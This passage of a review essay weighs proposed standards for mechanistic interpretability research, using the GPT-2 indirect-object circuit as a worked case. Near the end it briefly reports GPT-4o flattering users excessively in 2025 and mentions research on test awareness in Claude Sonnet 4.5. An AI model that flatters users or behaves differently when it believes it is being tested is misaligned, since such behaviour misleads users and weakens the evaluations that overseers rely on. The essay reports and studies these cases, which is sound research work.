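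No family meets all three criteria, but the ratings are best read as informed opinion because the paper's main text gives no scoring procedure. The rating for SAEs agrees with the evidence that dictionary items change with the random starting point. Lee and colleagues also cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that failed on ordinary web text. A single rating for a whole family hides differences between studies, since one probe study may include a precise prediction and another may include none.

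A harder problem is that a claim can meet all three criteria without describing a mechanism. "This model makes more mistakes when the prompt exceeds 10,000 words" is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but anyone could discover it without looking inside the model. Lee and colleagues partly address this by requiring that claims used for debugging also have a stable component, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. They think many current mechanistic explanations don't meet these requirements.

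### Stated assumptions

Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state the assumptions behind their conclusions, as econometricians do. Suppose an economist finds that people who took a training course earn 10% more than similar people who did not. To conclude that the course raised their wages, she has to assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who took it would not have earned more even without it. She also has to assume that one person's training doesn't affect another person's wages. The 10% gap is not evidence for either assumption. Economists still argue about such studies, but stating the assumptions lets them argue about whether those assumptions hold.

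Lin and Liu would require five things of an interpretability paper:

1. The abstract says whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the researchers test it, show how the conclusion would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
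5. The paper discusses what would remain of the conclusion if key assumptions failed.

They also list common results that researchers mistake for tests of an assumption.

| Result | Assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|
| Patching a component changes the output | The effect does not run through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Steering with an SAE item changes behaviour | The item is a basic unit, and this dictionary is the right one |
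| A search finds a close match between the network and a proposed algorithm | The match was there before the search and is not a product of it |
| Removing a concept from one place has no effect | The model does not store the concept across many places |

Researchers may paste the same assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish serious statements from perfunctory ones, but they also supply templates for authors to copy, which may make the problem worse. The rule is also limited to papers with causal wording. When critics say that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, Lin and Liu reply that engineering papers can describe their results without causal claims. That would reduce explicit overclaiming, but many readers would still infer a cause from a phrase like "the circuit for addition".

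Some critics think formal disclosure is premature. Its proponents reply that the rule doesn't impose any particular theory of causation, and that researchers would only have to write down the assumptions their interventions already depend on. This seems right, and it makes disclosure the easiest of the five proposals to adopt. However, a reader who learns that a conclusion depends on the absence of parallel pathways still doesn't know whether any exist.

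### Objectives before new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what those methods should achieve. They want definitions and evaluation to take priority, without a pause in new methods.

Their model of a good definition is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change to an input x that would change the model's decision f:

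minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

A rejected loan applicant might be told that she would have got the loan if her income were £2,000 higher. Anyone with access to the model can check whether that change reverses the decision. Much work on "human-understandable concepts" has no comparable test because researchers have not said what counts as a concept. Even a precisely defined explanation may not be useful. Telling the applicant that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger could be perfectly faithful to the model and still not help her.

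Their checklist for a paper has five questions:

1. Does it define its objective precisely, for a stated use and audience?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that suits the objective?
4. Does it describe a concrete application?
5. Does it evaluate the explanation with people in the intended setting, or with a substitute that researchers have validated for that task?

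Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that perhaps no single paper can meet every point on the checklist. They aim their criticism mainly at methods that claim to help users, not at research on model internals for its own sake, so the checklist applies only partly to much of the work on circuits.

Deep learning researchers found methods that worked long before they had a theory of why, which is an awkward precedent for Moshkovitz and colleagues. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in its rising test scores, and interpretability has none. This is a good argument for finding a test, but a weaker one for settling definitions first. Regnault improved thermometers without an agreed theory of temperature, because he had a test that bad thermometers could fail. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that researchers can start from a definition, a desired property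 or a practical need.

Some researchers also object that existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations should consist of goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about old ones. Others object that quick, informal work helps practitioners sooner. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that good foundations save more effort in the long run by preventing dead ends, but they have no evidence from interpretability for this.

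### Guidelines that grow out of public review

Lan and colleagues doubt that anybody can write good rules yet, so they propose a way to develop them. They want one public platform for the replications, failed experiments and small corrections that researchers now post on forums, chat servers and social media, where others soon lose track of them. Anyone could propose a guideline there, such as "run test X before claiming a circuit", and others could challenge or revise it by citing experiments on the platform. Software would record which claims depend on which others and, if somebody refuted an assumption, warn followers of every claim that relied on it.

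Precedents for shared rules in other fields include the MIAME rules for microarrays, which many biologists failed to follow even when a journal required them to. Lan and colleagues say their guidelines should be minimal and open to change, and that nobody should trust the system until researchers have tried it in practice.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform has no users so far. Researchers have little reason to spend weeks checking someone else's figure when a new paper would do more for their careers. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews and partial results would earn people credit, as code repositories do for programmers. That depends on whether employers and funders come to value them.

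Voting might also discourage people from testing alternatives to a popular but mistaken guideline. Similarly, in Zollman's models, a community that shares everything at once can abandon the better option after a run of bad luck. The proposal reduces this risk by letting users hide the votes and build their own view of what a claim depends on.

### One circuit under five sets of rules

In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification, the task of completing the earlier sentence about Mary, John and the drink. They used activation patching to find the components responsible, and scored the model by the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Suppose they wanted to publish the claim "this circuit explains how the model chooses the name" under each proposal.

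| Proposal | What the researchers would have to add | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | A task on which knowing the circuit beats prompting or fine-tuning | Hardly anyone needs to fix this behaviour in this model |
| Scientific criteria | Predictions about new kinds of sentence, made before the test | Rival circuits may make the same predictions |
| Stated assumptions | A statement that the circuit includes every pathway, that patching opens no dormant one, and that the score captures the behaviour | Backup pathways are hard to rule out |
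| Objectives first | A definition of "explains", with an audience and a use | The audience is other researchers, so a user study makes little sense |
| Public review | Code, data and replies to critics | The review has no fixed end |

Several of these demands are reasonable responses to real gaps. Orgad and colleagues rate this circuit low in both concreteness and validation, although they value it as groundwork. Lan and colleagues report that a researcher retested it with causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps activations wherever the explanation implies the swap should not matter. The circuit recovered only fractions of the original effect. The researcher reported this in a forum comment and was unsure how to interpret it. The platform would preserve this kind of result. Lin and Liu's complaint that Wang's team never addressed Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways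 is less fair, because Makelov's paper came out a year after Wang's.

Lan and colleagues also tried an automated checklist on a simplified account of such a circuit. The account met eight of ten guidelines, but it did not show that the circuit was stable across random starting points or explore ties in pruning. A tie arises when two components seem equally unimportant, and removing one instead of the other may lead to a different final circuit. The checker was a language model that read the account but ran no experiments, so a false account that described the right tests could also score eight.

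The five sets of demands can pull in different directions. One of Lan and colleagues' suggested criteria is minimality, which means removing every component the behaviour can do without. Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether the circuit is complete, with every pathway included. Suppose component A normally chooses the name and component B takes over only when A fails. With invented scores and a tolerance of 0.2, the experiments might give:

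| What is running | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 3.0 |
| Only A | 2.9 |
| Only A and B | 2.9 |
| The whole model without A | 2.7 |
| The whole model without A and B | 0.1 |

The minimal circuit is A alone, because adding B changes nothing. The complete circuit has to include B, because the model keeps 90% of its score without A. The researchers can meet both requirements by claiming that the model relies on A in normal use and that A and B together are the only routes. This is more informative than calling either set of components "the circuit". Lan and colleagues support this approach in their other guidelines, where they advise auditors to remove several components together to look for backups.

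One well-chosen experiment can serve four of the proposals. Before testing new sentences, the researchers could publish a prediction that removing A will lower the score by less than 0.5 points and removing both A and B will lower it by more than 2.5. The prediction could fail, the experiment tests the assumption about pathways and gives "explains" a definite meaning, and reviewers can rerun it. But the workload grows quickly. Three sets of sentences, three ways of removing a component, two scores and five random starting points produce 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 90 results.

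Usefulness is the exception, because Wang's team would have needed to study a different behaviour, probably in a larger model, to satisfy it. Orgad and colleagues don't require every paper to be immediately useful, so the circuit doesn't break their rule. But a conference that made usefulness a condition of publication would have rejected the work, along with the later research that builds on it.

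### The case against fixing rules now

Methods may change before anyone finishes writing rules for them. If a committee had started writing a detailed standard for SAEs in 2023, it might have appeared just as the Google DeepMind team was giving SAEs a lower priority. Lan and colleagues reply that broad approaches such as patching, steering and circuit discovery will last, as good programming habits outlast particular tools. But even patching needs new rules for mixture-of-experts models, because patching can change which experts the model uses.

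Tests seem to stay useful longer than methods. Comparison with random networks exposed faulty saliency maps in 2018 and was still informative for sparse autoencoders in 2025, so a rule requiring this kind of null test would have remained useful as methods changed.

Lan and colleagues also argue that starting early reveals where people disagree, and that the literature will be harder to organise if everyone waits. These are better arguments for drafting rules now than for enforcing them. Lan and colleagues propose a short draft that researchers can revise, so those who fear that standards will stifle new ideas may accept it.

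Another worry is that people will mistake a completed checklist for a correct result. A small pilot study in Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) shows how this could happen. Navaie read ten AI alignment papers, two of them on mechanistic interpretability, and looked for five good practices. Nine papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The study had only one reader, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Still, a checklist that gave one point for discussing limitations and one for independent verification would give nine of these papers half marks, even though they cited no independent check of their results.

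Navaie still favours rules, and proposes a code of eight principles for safety research. The code is meant to make claims easier to inspect and does not certify that a system is safe. In a trial on eight papers, raters using the code's scoring guide agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79. This is evidence that people can apply the guide consistently, but not that papers with higher scores are more often right.

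Scores can also lose their meaning once a career or a product launch depends on them. Suppose a conference accepts only circuits that preserve at least 90% of a model's performance. Researchers can always pass by adding more components, since the whole network preserves 100%. They can also search for a favourable way to measure. With three ways to remove components and four ways to score the output, there are 12 combinations. If a bad circuit has a 10% chance of passing under each, and the chances are independent, the probability that it passes at least once is

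1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

Real combinations would overlap, which would lower the figure, but it would still be well above 10%. Researchers can prevent this search by choosing the measure before the experiment or reporting all 12 results. Lan and colleagues recommend registering measures in advance, and Navaie's code includes seven mechanisms against gaming.

The last objection is that different purposes need different tests. Lan and colleagues inadvertently illustrate this with an imagined audit of a medical study. Researchers claim to have found the components that let a model flag possible heart attacks, and they measure success by the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors recalculate using the difference between the logits of "urgent" and "not urgent". Several components now seem to have no effect or the opposite effect, so the auditors reject the claim. Lan and colleagues then recommend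 logit differences over raw probabilities more generally.

Probability and logit difference can disagree only because a language model can produce words other than "urgent" and "not urgent", as in the earlier example about the capital of France. If a hospital sends an alert whenever the probability of "urgent" exceeds 50%, probability is what matters to its patients. A fixed rule in favour of logit differences would exclude the more relevant measure. Requiring researchers to report both measures and justify their choice would avoid this mistake and still expose the discrepancy the auditors found.

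### Doubts about the whole field

Some critics think that better rules would be wasted effort because interpretability itself is unlikely to succeed. Potts (2025) answers six versions of this view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay he wrote for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised.

The most fundamental doubt is that capable networks may be too complex for any explanation to be both faithful and simple enough to use. Potts replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a reason to try, but it doesn't answer the doubt, since a system can be fully accessible and still have no short explanation.

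Other critics say AI is a branch of engineering and can advance by trial and error, or that interpretability by definition analyses models rather than improving them. Potts thinks engineers also need theories in the long run, and that the definition is too narrow. He lists improvements that came from studying networks' internals. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

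Potts also discusses the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat systems designed around human knowledge. He points out that findings about a network's internals can help networks scale. For example, researchers studied how transformers represent the position of each word, found limits in the original scheme, and developed others that helped models handle much longer texts. He calls this interpretability "in a broad sense". By that definition, nearly any careful study of a network would count, so the example provides little evidence about whether circuits or SAEs are worth the effort.

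Potts finds it hardest to answer the criticism that interpretability has not made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or any other mechanistic analysis. Potts writes that he still lacks a success story. Anthropic's experiment on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the month after his essay, is closer to what he was looking for.

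If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make the model behave badly. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them. He advises the field to deepen its theory, study problems people care about, improve more models and depend less on AI safety for its purpose.

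He ends by reminding discouraged colleagues that people once dismissed number theory and neural networks as irrelevant, though such lists rarely include fields that critics were right to dismiss.
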